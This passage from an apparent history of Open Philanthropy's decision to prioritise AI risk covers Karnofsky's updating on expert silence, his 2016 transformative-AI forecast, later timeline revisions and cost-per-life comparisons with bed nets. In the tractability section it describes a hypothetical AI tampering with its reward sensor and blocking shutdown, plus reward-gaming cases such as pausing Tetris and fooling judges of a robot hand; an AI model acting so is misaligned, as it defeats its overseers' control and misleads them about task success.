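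That was a generous reading. The letter was broad, and the accompanying list of research priorities included unemployment and the legal liability of autonomous systems. The list also included the loss of control over superintelligent machines, but it quoted an earlier panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. People could sign the letter without agreeing with Bostrom. Mitchell signed, though a year before he had expected no significant concern for decades. So did Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. By 2016 Etzioni was publicly disputing the danger, and *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) argued against him.

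By August GiveWell's staff were unsure how many signatories thought loss of control was worth researching, but they argued that the letter was a reason for concern either way. If the signatories meant to support such research, then experts were taking the problem seriously. If not, they had signed a document that mentioned it and had not explained why they disagreed, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the question were not doing so.

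The argument is coherent because a detailed rebuttal from the same people would have counted against the concern, so not every response would have supported it. The two readings are not equally strong evidence, though. Experts who have studied a danger and fear it give you a reason to think it is real, whereas if they have not studied it, you learn only that their lack of worry should not reassure you.

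Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had not taken the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He concluded from everything he knew by then, including reports from the conference, that his guess that there were strong unstated counterarguments had been "falsified". If leading researchers had such arguments, a conference about AI risk was an obvious place to make them. But the organisers were already worried about AI, and researchers who thought the subject silly had less reason to go.

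The response did support Karnofsky on one point. At the October 2013 meeting, he and Amodei had said it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky had said it was hard. When the Future of Life Institute invited applications for Musk's money, it received about 300, requesting nearly $100 million in total. Researchers were evidently no longer too embarrassed to apply, although funding attracts applicants in most fields.

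### How much their silence could show

Karnofsky did not put numbers on this change of mind, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose he began 70% sure that experts had strong unpublished counterarguments. If they did, the chance that he would find none in the reviews and debates about the book was 20%. If they did not, it was 80% rather than 100%, because he might mistake a weak argument for a strong one. He then finds none. The probability that strong counterarguments exist and he finds none is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability that they don't exist and he finds none is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. His confidence that they exist should fall to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.24), or about 37%.

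The 20% is the easiest number to dispute. By Karnofsky's own theory in 2012, the experts had good arguments and couldn't be bothered to publish them. A professor who would not spend an afternoon rebutting MIRI might not spend one rebutting Bostrom either. The result changes a lot with this assumption:

| Chance that existing counterarguments would stay hidden | Confidence that they exist, after none appear |
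|---|---|
| 20% | 37% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 60% | 64% |
| 80% | 70% |

In the last row, silence is equally likely either way, so it should not change his mind. That row is probably close to the situation before 2014, when few researchers had any reason to answer a small nonprofit. The book and the publicity that followed gave them more reason to reply. GiveWell's staff also made what they called "fairly extensive attempts" to find sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, which included approaching senior computer scientists.

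The reports that Bostrom's points were new to researchers are useful because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to write a rebuttal. If such reports are twice as likely when there are no hidden counterarguments, the probability that hidden counterarguments exist falls from 64% to about 47%, or from 37% to about 23%. The case against hidden counterarguments is therefore fairly good, but most of it comes from private conversations that outsiders cannot check.

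It also depends on who decides what counts as a strong argument. In 2011 Karnofsky thought his own intuitions about AI did not matter much, but by 2015 he and his colleagues were judging the objections of people like Brooks themselves, helped by technical advice from Amodei and Steinhardt. They had also moved the burden of proof. Karnofsky had once wanted MIRI to show that its concerns were sound, but GiveWell was now looking for someone to show that the risks were not worth preparing for. This is much harder than showing that the risks are unlikely or far away. The staff readily accepted that the risks might be both, but thought that extreme uncertainty favoured preparing when the danger was plausible and the potential stakes extremely large.

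Researchers continued to object in later years. Grace (2017), who was worried about AI herself, reviewed machine learning researchers' comments on what other people get wrong about it. Comments about social consequences such as unemployment did not trouble her much, because social scientists had not settled those questions either. But she thought the researchers probably did consider her mistaken about AI itself, "at least a bit". Wilks (2019) complained that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods, goals and successes. Wilks contrasted him with Joseph Weizenbaum, who had built the chatbot ELIZA before warning the public about it.

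Wilks's complaint bears on Karnofsky's eventual conclusion, which went further than denying that experts had a secret rebuttal. He decided that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, because the problem mixed technical and social questions, did not match any recognisable near-term problem, and did not fit naturally into any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. His conclusion explains the experts' silence well and fits what Russell and Dietterich told Berger. But people can think about a subject for longer than anyone else and still lack some of the knowledge it requires, and if there are no experts, nobody is well placed to catch their mistakes.

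### A smaller change of mind about machine learning

Karnofsky also changed his mind about the technology, though he considered this change less important. Reinforcement learning produces a system that acts, and unlike the route planner he had pictured in 2012, the system need not contain a list of options that a person could inspect. Deep learning makes inspection harder because the network stores what it has learned in a huge set of numbers with no obvious individual meanings.

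Karnofsky came to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and that both methods made it extremely hard to see how a system reached its decisions. He had recognised these possibilities earlier but thought both unlikely. On the second point he had moved closer to Yudkowsky, who had told the October 2013 meeting that a program's internal state is often opaque at first and becomes only partly transparent later. Karnofsky did not abandon the idea of tool AI, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

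Steinhardt gave GiveWell another technical reason for concern. A system with false beliefs will make wrong predictions and can learn from them, but a system that has learned the wrong values may never encounter anything that corrects them.

Karnofsky's beliefs about machine learning and about its researchers are both empirical. He said his most important change of view in this period was in how he explained the experts' silence. He could have made that change without learning anything new about how AI works, and it would have been just as relevant to a donor who cared only about people alive today. The size of the stakes was still part of the argument, but he had accepted since at least 2011 that AI with the wrong goals could be an existential risk.

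The change left open whether AI was a good use of Open Philanthropy's money. In March 2015 biosecurity was still its first priority among global catastrophic risks, and the staff did not know what AI research would still need funding after Musk's gift. Karnofsky worried that the events that had convinced him had also convinced other donors, and that the cause was therefore no longer neglected. The staff resumed their interviews that spring. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015), Beckstead questioned Christiano, then a Berkeley doctoral student, about the risks. By September, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), the staff had raised the priority of AI and were considering a full-time hire. That year Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world.

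## The May 2016 forecast of transformative AI

Karnofsky published his new estimate on 6 May 2016, in the post that announced AI risk as a priority. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that someone would develop "transformative AI" by 2036. He also wrote that he had seen no data or arguments that should make anyone confident about the date, and that trying to estimate the probability might be "an entirely futile exercise". But he spent much of the post explaining why he thought his number was more than a guess.

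### Two definitions

Karnofsky suggested that philanthropists compare a possible development with the most significant ones in history, which he took to be the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought that most of Open Philanthropy's causes could not lead to anything comparable. His first, rough definition of transformative AI was AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as either revolution.

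His second definition was more detailed. AI would count as transformative if it fitted any of three descriptions:

1. AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people eventually see as the main cause of such a transition.
2. AI systems that could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and for roughly what it costs to employ people.
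3. AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main cause of such a transition.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, but Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first.

Both are broader than AGI or Bostrom's superintelligence. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might be transformative even if it could do little else. Having more routes to transformative AI makes it more likely that one of them will work, but it also makes the forecast less informative about the danger that worried MIRI. A government could use AI to watch its whole population without any system pursuing goals of its own, so transformative AI could arrive without raising the value alignment problem in its most serious form.

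### What "robust" meant

Karnofsky held the 10% figure with "moderate robustness". He was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%.

A probability is robust if more research is unlikely to change it much. You might give a 50% chance to heads in a coin toss, and also to one of the players in a tennis match between two people you have never heard of. An hour of reading about the players could easily move your tennis estimate to 90%, but no amount of reading about coins will change your estimate for heads.

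Both of Karnofsky's figures were minimums, and he did not say how far above 10% his best guess was. In 2010 he had refused to put any minimum, however low, on SI's chance of success, although that estimate would have been about a charity's success rather than the arrival of a technology.

### Surveys, hardware and false alarms

Karnofsky began with the evidence he expected readers to find most useful, although he gave it little weight himself. Muehlhauser (2016), who had left MIRI to work for Open Philanthropy, reviewed it for him. In the best survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming nothing seriously disrupted scientific progress.

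| Probability that such machines exist | Median year given | Mean year given |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

Both dates in the first row fell within Karnofsky's 20 years, and the survey described something harder to build than transformative AI. But he suspected most answers were off the cuff. Scientists who answer such questions may be unusually excited about AI and so give dates that are too early. They may also have projected past progress forward without allowing for the money and people entering the field, which would make their dates too late. Muehlhauser worried that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems implausible and anything later seems overconfident. On a chart of past predictions, the median date appeared to have moved about a year later each year.

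Forecasters who work from hardware usually estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then work out when a computer that powerful will be affordable. Muehlhauser found estimates of that date ranging from "already, for about $3 an hour" to the 2080s. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck. He noted that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home with others in the wild. The hardware forecasts roughly agreed with the expert surveys, but this was weak confirmation because many of the experts probably already knew those forecasts.

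Some people told Karnofsky to discount researchers' optimism heavily because the field had raised so many false alarms. Muehlhauser's (2016) review, *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, found plenty of optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

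But early AI forecasts were less overoptimistic than their reputation suggests. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Muehlhauser found few experts after about 1973 who discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was about selling programs for narrow tasks.

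Karnofsky concluded that there had been one real false alarm, but that it was not a strong reason to reject his estimate. He also admitted that he and his colleagues would have had a substantial chance of believing the false alarm at the time.

### Deep learning and the list of open problems

Karnofsky gave more weight to recent progress and to a few researchers' views of it. His colleague Daniel Dewey had compiled a list of results that impressed academic AI researchers. One came from ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. A program makes an error if the correct label is not among its five best guesses. The best entry's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Much of the gain came in 2012, when a deep learning system improved on the previous year's result by 9.4 percentage points, about three times the usual annual improvement.

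Speech recognition had improved in a similar way. On a standard set of recorded telephone calls, the older statistical method got about 24% of the transcription wrong in 2011. Neural networks cut this to about 16% in the same year and to about 8% by 2015. Another deep learning system learned to play many Atari video games about as well as people do, without special tuning for each game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five.

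Some of these results were narrower than they sound. Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a copy posted ten days later, notes in its footnotes that image classifiers did badly on pictures very unlike those in the contest. The Atari researchers had trained a separate copy of their system for each game. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether AlphaGo should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware had gone into it.

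He found it more interesting that one general method had produced all of them. Many people he spoke to assumed that AI would need a separate insight for each kind of task, so a program that could read scientific papers would help little in building one that could design experiments. Others thought that the brain might reuse a few procedures, and that a few general methods might therefore be enough for AI. Karnofsky thought that neither neuroscience nor AI research could yet show which view was right. He saw a real possibility that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough.

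To judge how likely this was, he turned to three technical advisers: Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, a researcher at Google Brain. All three were his friends and early in their careers. Over several months they wrote a document listing the "core open problems" in AI, which were important kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced. Three other early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices.

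Karnofsky did not publish the list, but he said that the number of problems was not clearly large and that some might share a solution. He thought many might be solved by further work on deep learning. None clearly required decades of trial and error, whereas someone trying to grow meat from stem cells could already name several steps that would involve slow experiments and regulatory approval. Together, the group's estimates implied at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years.

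Karnofsky named unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, as one problem that might prove very difficult and slow the whole field down. Instead it became one of the main reasons for the field's later progress, because language models acquire most of their knowledge this way.

### Why he no longer saw a Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky had spent years objecting to arguments that multiplied enormous stakes by a tiny or unknown probability, including arguments about AI risk. He still held that "I can't prove that the probability is very low" is no reason to think it reasonably high. But he thought his position had changed, because he had looked for evidence that could have supported a low estimate and had not found it. He would have given a much lower figure if the advisers' list had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given lower odds. Surveys with much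 later dates, or hardware trends that put brain-like computing power decades away, would also have changed his view.

He also thought that 10% was large enough that he could distinguish it from smaller probabilities. For comparison, he gave a chance of 5% or less to stem-cell meat competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. He gave the same chance to a single drug being highly effective against many kinds of cancer in that time. Both estimates excluded cases where AI was the main cause of the advance. He thought that without the investigation, these advances might have looked about as likely as transformative AI. He expected to need at least six to twelve more months of work to find a good reason to go below 10%.

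This is a real answer to his old objection. A mugger's victim has no evidence about the threat and no way of getting any, but Karnofsky could say what would have changed his mind. But he did not always keep to this standard. He argued that a figure below 10% "would have no solid justification" a few paragraphs after saying that there was no solid basis for any estimate. If nobody can justify a number, it isn't clear why those who prefer 4% should bear the burden of proof.

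It is also uncertain how easily the inquiry could have reached the opposite conclusion. Karnofsky needed people who knew the latest research and were willing to spend months on speculation that would do little for their careers. Researchers who thought transformative AI was a century away had less reason to volunteer. The optimists of the 1950s and 1960s had been able young researchers too, and they had believed that a few great principles explained all intelligent behaviour and that work on chess would uncover them. A similar group in 1960 might well have produced a short list of open problems.

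Readers could not check the list themselves. Karnofsky said that he had discussed his conclusions in confidence with many other AI researchers and had seen few signs that the conclusions were clearly unreasonable, though he did not claim that the researchers agreed with him. He wrote that he could not realistically aim to convince outsiders, who would have to become technical experts or build their own relationships of trust with some. In 2012 he had criticised SI because impressive outsiders did not endorse its claims, but his own forecast now depended on a handful of people whose reasoning outsiders could not see.

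Karnofsky's 10% is only the chance that transformative AI arrives by 2036. A donor also needs to know how risky it would be and what anyone could do about those risks, which he left for later posts. Suppose it would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a research programme would prevent one in 20 of those catastrophes. The programme's chance of averting a catastrophe by 2036 would then be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which is above the 0.01% threshold he had suggested for SI in 2010. With the 1% chance of arrival that he was highly confident of, it would be one in 20,000, or half the threshold. Whether the case passed his old test could therefore depend on the 10% figure, which was less robust than the 1%.

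The forecast does not depend on any moral view. Someone who cared only about people already alive would have as much reason to accept it as Bostrom would, and most people alive in 2016 could expect to still be alive in 2036.

### Cotra's model and later revisions

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to replace this kind of judgement with a model that others could inspect. According to Open Philanthropy's 2024 summary, she estimated how much computation training a transformative system would take, and when leading developers could afford it as algorithms improved, computing became cheaper and budgets grew.

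Her *Draft report on AI timelines* became known as "biological anchors" because she based some of its estimates on living things. One estimate started from the computation a human brain performs as it grows up, and another from all the computation in evolutionary history. Her central estimates of the computation required with 2020 methods ranged from about 10²⁸ operations for the first to about 10⁴¹ for the second, a ten-trillion-fold difference. She then assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit. After weighting the estimates by how plausible she found them, she gave transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050.

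Karnofsky drew on this and other work by his staff in *Where AI forecasting stands today*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He still put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at "more than 10%", and he now also gave estimates of about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

These dates soon began to look late. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She later gave a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by 2031 or 2032 that was considerably easier to reach than transformative AI as she had defined it.

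In December 2025, Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that Open Philanthropy had done harm by promoting dates that were much too late. He did not accept its 10% chance by 2036 as a defence. He compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling passengers there is a 10% chance it will go down as early as next week, while someone else is trying to get them into the lifeboats. Yudkowsky thought 10% was disastrously low, whereas in 2016 Karnofsky had prepared for critics who would find it too high.

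One reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* came from someone, evidently Karnofsky, who had overseen Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. He now put the chance of transformative AI above 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so", and accepted that his earlier dates might count as bad. But he said that very few people had made comparably specific forecasts that looked more correct, and that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had seemed more than enough reason to act urgently. Another commenter thought the model's main mistake was leaving out how much AI would speed up its own development, which Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson corrected in a 2023 report.

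Some people close to the organisation had expected AI sooner. Ord reported that in 2017 he asked eight people, most of them well-known Future of Humanity Institute staff, when they expected AGI, and six gave a median date of 2035 or earlier. MacAskill recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy had expected it in 10 to 20 years. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people who worked closely with the organisation wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared drawing others into building AI. If these memories are accurate, insiders were discussing earlier dates among themselves than outsiders saw.

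### The definitions in late 2026

The 20 years are only half over, and reaching 2036 without transformative AI would not prove a forecast of "at least 10%" wrong. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that past long-range forecasts were often too vague for anyone to judge their accuracy.

Karnofsky's first definition has this problem, because people may not recognise an industrial revolution in its first decade. Cotra made the idea measurable by looking at economic growth. The Industrial Revolution raised the world's annual growth rate roughly tenfold, from about 0.1% to about 1%. A similar jump from today's 2–3% would mean growth of 20–30% a year, enough to double the world economy in under four years. Nothing like that has happened, so Matthew Barnett, who also replied to Yudkowsky, thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable under Cotra's definition.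 But her definition is about the growth AI would cause if people used it everywhere it was profitable, so a system could qualify before growth rises if people are slow to adopt it.

The research test in Karnofsky's second definition is closer to being met than it was in 2016. In 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Christiano had given a chance of about 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. AI systems have since proved well-known conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove. But Karnofsky asked for systems that could do all of a scientist's work in developing a world-changing technology, and that can include laboratory work, which a proof doesn't require. People can tell that a technology has changed the world only in hindsight, so the test may be met some years before anyone can confirm it.

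AI has advanced further in software than in any other kind of paid work. Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described AI completing very large programming jobs when the results were easy to check. METR, a group that evaluates AI, tracks the length of programming tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. During 2025 that length doubled about every three and a half months, a rate of more than tenfold a year.

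Even so, AI does not yet meet the employment test. Much of the world's work is farming, building, cooking and looking after people, and robots cannot do most of it at the cost of a human worker. The alternative version, half of all wages, is easier to meet because desk jobs pay more on average. But AI has to do those jobs unaided to count, and many of them produce work that is harder to check than a program. Unemployment figures cannot settle whether AI meets the test, because the test concerns what AI could do. The third description requires AI-based surveillance and weapons to cause a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and they have not yet done so.

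Forecasters who expect rapid progress also place the main milestones in the future. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defined this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again.

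Anthropic, which Amodei now runs, expected faster progress. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. Even if Anthropic's forecast is a few years too early, Amodei, who advised on the 2016 forecast, will have helped to build the kind of AI that he gave at least modest odds of arriving by 2036.

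Karnofsky's 10% therefore looks too low, if anything. His reasoning has also held up fairly well, since a small number of general methods have advanced AI much further than many specialised ones did. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, criticised effective altruists in 2015 for worrying about a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he wrote that he had been wrong, that he had trusted mainstream institutions to notice anything so important, and that he now took this community's predictions much more seriously. He is not a neutral judge, because he works for the renamed Open Philanthropy. The successes he lists are also mostly about how fast AI would improve and how much companies would spend on it, which is good evidence about when transformative AI will arrive but much weaker evidence about how dangerous it will be.

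## The May 2016 decision, and whether it needed future generations

A donor with a correct forecast of transformative AI would still not know whether money could make it safer. Karnofsky addressed that question in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, using Open Philanthropy's three criteria for choosing causes. He thought that AI risk was extremely important, that other funders badly neglected it, and that its tractability, meaning how much anyone could do about it, was reasonable.

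### Importance

Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm, for example by speeding up medical research and preventing traffic accidents. But he saw two dangers that could become global catastrophes.

He worried that people would misuse AI. If it greatly sped up the development of some powerful technology, terrorists or an authoritarian government might get hold of that technology, and he thought the possible damage was "nearly limitless". He also worried about accidents, in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal. Testers might miss this, because harmful behaviour can look clever, or may appear only in complicated situations that nobody thought to test. Companies or countries racing to release their systems might skip precautions.

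He did not put a probability on either danger. He tentatively thought that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but that it might be likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. The researchers he spoke to disagreed widely about this, and he could imagine changing his mind within a year. He was less inclined to work on unemployment and inequality, since they would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

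He concluded that AI was "something of an outlier" in importance for an organisation that thought in terms of expected value and was willing to bet on unlikely events with enormous effects. In a footnote, he explained that he meant AI scored much higher than the vast majority of causes. He considered a few others comparably important, but none more important. He did not specify in either the sentence or the footnote whose welfare he was counting.

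Karnofsky mainly compared AI with Open Philanthropy's work on American policy. He thought the stakes in AI were so much higher than in any policy issue the organisation had taken on that they more than made up for AI having only a 10% chance of becoming relevant within 20 years. He did not compare AI with bed nets. That comparison would better test whether he needed his concern for future generations to justify the decision, because he had said in 2014 that without that concern he would probably have favoured the global poor.

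### Neglectedness and tractability

Few people were trying to make AI safer in 2016, though many were building it. Most organisations working on the risks had ties to effective altruism, and their staff seldom had much experience in mainstream machine learning. Academic researchers had little professional incentive to join them. Karnofsky had worried in 2015 that Musk's gift had made the cause less neglected. By 2016 Musk was putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale.

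Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He still thought transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and that preparing for something so distant and poorly understood "could easily be futile". He had given weight to the argument that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that earlier safety research would be useless.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, if AI had a real chance of becoming transformative within 20 years, the methods of 2016 might still be in use when it did, so the forecast affected his view of tractability as well as importance. Second, he had learned more about specific technical problems and now thought many were worth studying regardless of when transformative AI arrived.

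His main example was a system that learns by maximising a reward signal. DeepMind's Atari player received the game score as its reward, and it could raise the score only by playing well. A more capable system with access to the outside world might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports its reward, set it to the maximum, and then stop people from switching the system off or undoing the change. This would correctly solve the problem its programmers had set. The behaviour might appear only once the system was capable enough to carry it out, by which time it could have passed every test.

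Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024) lists some harmless cases of the same kind. One program paused a game of Tetris forever so that it would never lose. Another was supposed to control a robot hand, and used the camera angle to make human judges believe the hand had completed its task.

In June Karnofsky added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a new paper that set out several such problems for machine learning researchers. His advisers Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt co-wrote it with others, which suggests that the research he hoped to fund was already starting. He was therefore relying on the same few people for both the forecast and the evidence that something could be done.

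Karnofsky thought supporting researchers might be valuable even if their first results proved useless, because more people with technical skills would then be thinking about the risks. He did not claim that any particular project would work. He compared this approach with Open Philanthropy's slow, long-term support for groups working on immigration and macroeconomic policy.

His verdict on tractability was therefore rather weak. He saw "a reasonable amount of potential", and thought it was enough because the cause was so important and neglected. This is the step where an unnoticed moral premise could affect the argument most. Doubt about whether the research will help matters a great deal if only people alive today count, but counting trillions of future lives can make AI risk important enough to outweigh almost any such doubt.

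### A bet of staff time

Karnofsky described the decision as a larger bet than Open Philanthropy was making on any other cause that year, though mainly of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He saw few grants that were ready to make, and he normally preferred causes where good grants were easy to find. He made an exception because he thought a year of work would put Open Philanthropy in a much better position to find them. He promised to review the decision after about a year.

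He and his colleagues had also been seeking feedback on their plans from AI researchers they did not know well, making a special effort to find sceptics. They had requested 35 conversations and held 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive but had not thought much about the subject, and the conversations made the staff slightly more confident.

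A slight change seems about right. A few prominent researchers who the staff thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, so the people most likely to object were probably under-represented. Researchers may also be polite to someone planning to fund their field. But the conversations fit what Karnofsky had concluded about the experts' silence, since most of those who talked had no worked-out reason to dismiss the risks.

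He ended with a list of his reservations:

- His forecast was debatable, and he could not publish all of the evidence for it.
- His advisers and the effective altruism community might be an echo chamber.
- Publicity about AI risk might lead to exaggerated news stories and premature regulation.
- AI companies and academics might do all the necessary work without Open Philanthropy.
- It might be futile to plan for risks so far off.
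- Catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy to prevent.

All six are about facts or methods. Karnofsky did not add that future people might matter less than he assumed, although two years earlier he had told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he was not at all confident about his values. Perhaps he thought the case did not depend on his values, or he may have taken some concern for the future for granted.

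### What he wrote about the future

Karnofsky did not mention future generations, the far future or human extinction in the post. He came closest when he wrote that the damage from misuse could include "long-lasting or even permanent effects on the world as a whole". Caring whether such effects are permanent requires caring about people who come later. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power for 50 years would be terrible for people alive in 2016, but hardly any of them would live to see whether it lasted for another thousand.

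The definition of a global catastrophic risk may also bring in the far future. Karnofsky called misuse and accidents potential global catastrophic risks "as we've defined it", and Berger had defined such risks in 2014 by their power to change humanity's very long-term course. A regular reader would have known this definition, but Karnofsky did not use it to argue that AI mattered more than other causes.

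He said that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was negligible, he would still have considered the cause important enough to be a focus area, but "we would not be prioritizing it as highly as we plan to this year".

On Bostrom's argument, a disaster in 2100 is nearly as bad as one in 2030, because almost all of humanity's possible future is lost either way, so the date should make little difference to how important the cause is. But the date mattered enough to Karnofsky to change his plans, which counts against the idea that he was simply multiplying by an astronomical number of future lives. This isn't conclusive, because a donor who cares only about the far future also has reasons to deal with near dangers first. Later donors can handle later dangers, and research done now is more likely to be relevant to systems built soon.

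The other half of his answer suggests the opposite. Karnofsky would have made AI a focus area even if transformative AI were at least 20 years away, and quite possibly 100, in which case many of the people it endangered would not yet have been born in 2016. Someone who cared only about people already alive could agree if AI were 30 years off, since most of them would still be living, but would find it hard to agree if it were 80 years off. The expected timing of AI therefore seems to have determined how high a priority it was, while some concern for later generations may have helped make it a focus area at all.

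### Counting only people alive in 2016

Karnofsky did not publish an estimate of how many present lives the work might save, but a rough one is easy to make. About 7.4 billion people were alive in 2016. Suppose, following his forecast, that there was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and a 1% chance that it would then kill everyone. The 1% is only an illustration of a risk that is "not very likely". The expected number of deaths is:

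7.4 billion × 0.10 × 0.01 = 7.4 million

If $100 million of research removed one hundredth of this risk, it would save 74,000 lives in expectation, at about $1,350 each. If it removed only one thousandth, it would save 7,400, at about $13,500 each.

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation (AMF)* (June 2016) estimated that distributing bed nets saved a child's life for about $3,500. GiveWell warned against taking this figure literally, and its model left out some benefits, such as preventing deaths among older children and adults. Even so, the estimate draws on decades of malaria research, whereas the fraction of the risk that AI research could remove is a guess. On the first guess, AI research is more than twice as good as bed nets, and on the second it is almost four times worse. AI research and bed nets would be equally good if $100 million of research removed about 1/260 of the risk.

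Because the sum only multiplies its inputs, a tenfold mistake in any of them changes the cost tenfold. This table keeps the 10% chance of transformative AI and varies the other two:

| Chance that transformative AI kills everyone | $100 million removes 1/100 of the risk | Removes 1/1,000 | Removes 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $135 per life | $1,350 | $13,500 |
| 1% | $1,350 | $13,500 | $135,000 |
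| 0.1% | $13,500 | $135,000 | $1.35 million |

The population is known almost exactly. Karnofsky's forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten, since he was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%, and the danger from AI once it arrived was even more uncertain. The fraction of the risk that research could remove is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody had a record of catastrophes that such research had prevented. The answer therefore depends most on tractability, the criterion that had long been Karnofsky's main concern.

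Measuring years of life instead of lives makes less difference than one might expect. Plant (2016), in *Are You Sure You Want To Donate To The Against Malaria Foundation?*, says GiveWell's $3,500 buys about 35 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health), or one for every $100. Gregory Lewis estimates that the average person alive has about 32 years left, using a simple calculation that subtracts the average age from life expectancy. On the better of the two guesses, AI research would cost about $42 for each year of life saved.

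But this assumes that everyone would otherwise die immediately. If the catastrophe came in 2036, some of the people alive in 2016 would already be dead and the rest would be 20 years older. Lewis's method would then give them only about 12 more years on average, and the cost would rise to roughly $110 per year of life saved, slightly worse than bed nets. The method underestimates how long older people live, since those who reach 58 usually live well past 70, but it is right that the cost rises the later the catastrophe comes. People who count only the present population should therefore worry less about a danger the further off it is.

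The sum also leaves out the benefits of reducing the risk of misuse and of catastrophes that would kill some people but not everyone, and the value of building a research field that others would later pay for. But it assumes that the research does no harm, and Karnofsky thought it would be easy to do harm in this area while trying to do good.

A modest concern for future people is enough to change the result. In 2014 Karnofsky had suggested that preventing extinction might be worth saving about five times the world's current population. At that value, the more pessimistic estimate of $13,500 per life falls to $2,700, which is better than bed nets. With the 10¹⁶ future lives used earlier to illustrate Bostrom's argument, spending $100 million to remove only one part in 100 million of the risk would cost about $1,000 per life. It would then hardly matter whether the chance of transformative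 AI was 10% or 1%, and most of Karnofsky's months of work on the forecast would have been unnecessary.

### The case for present people

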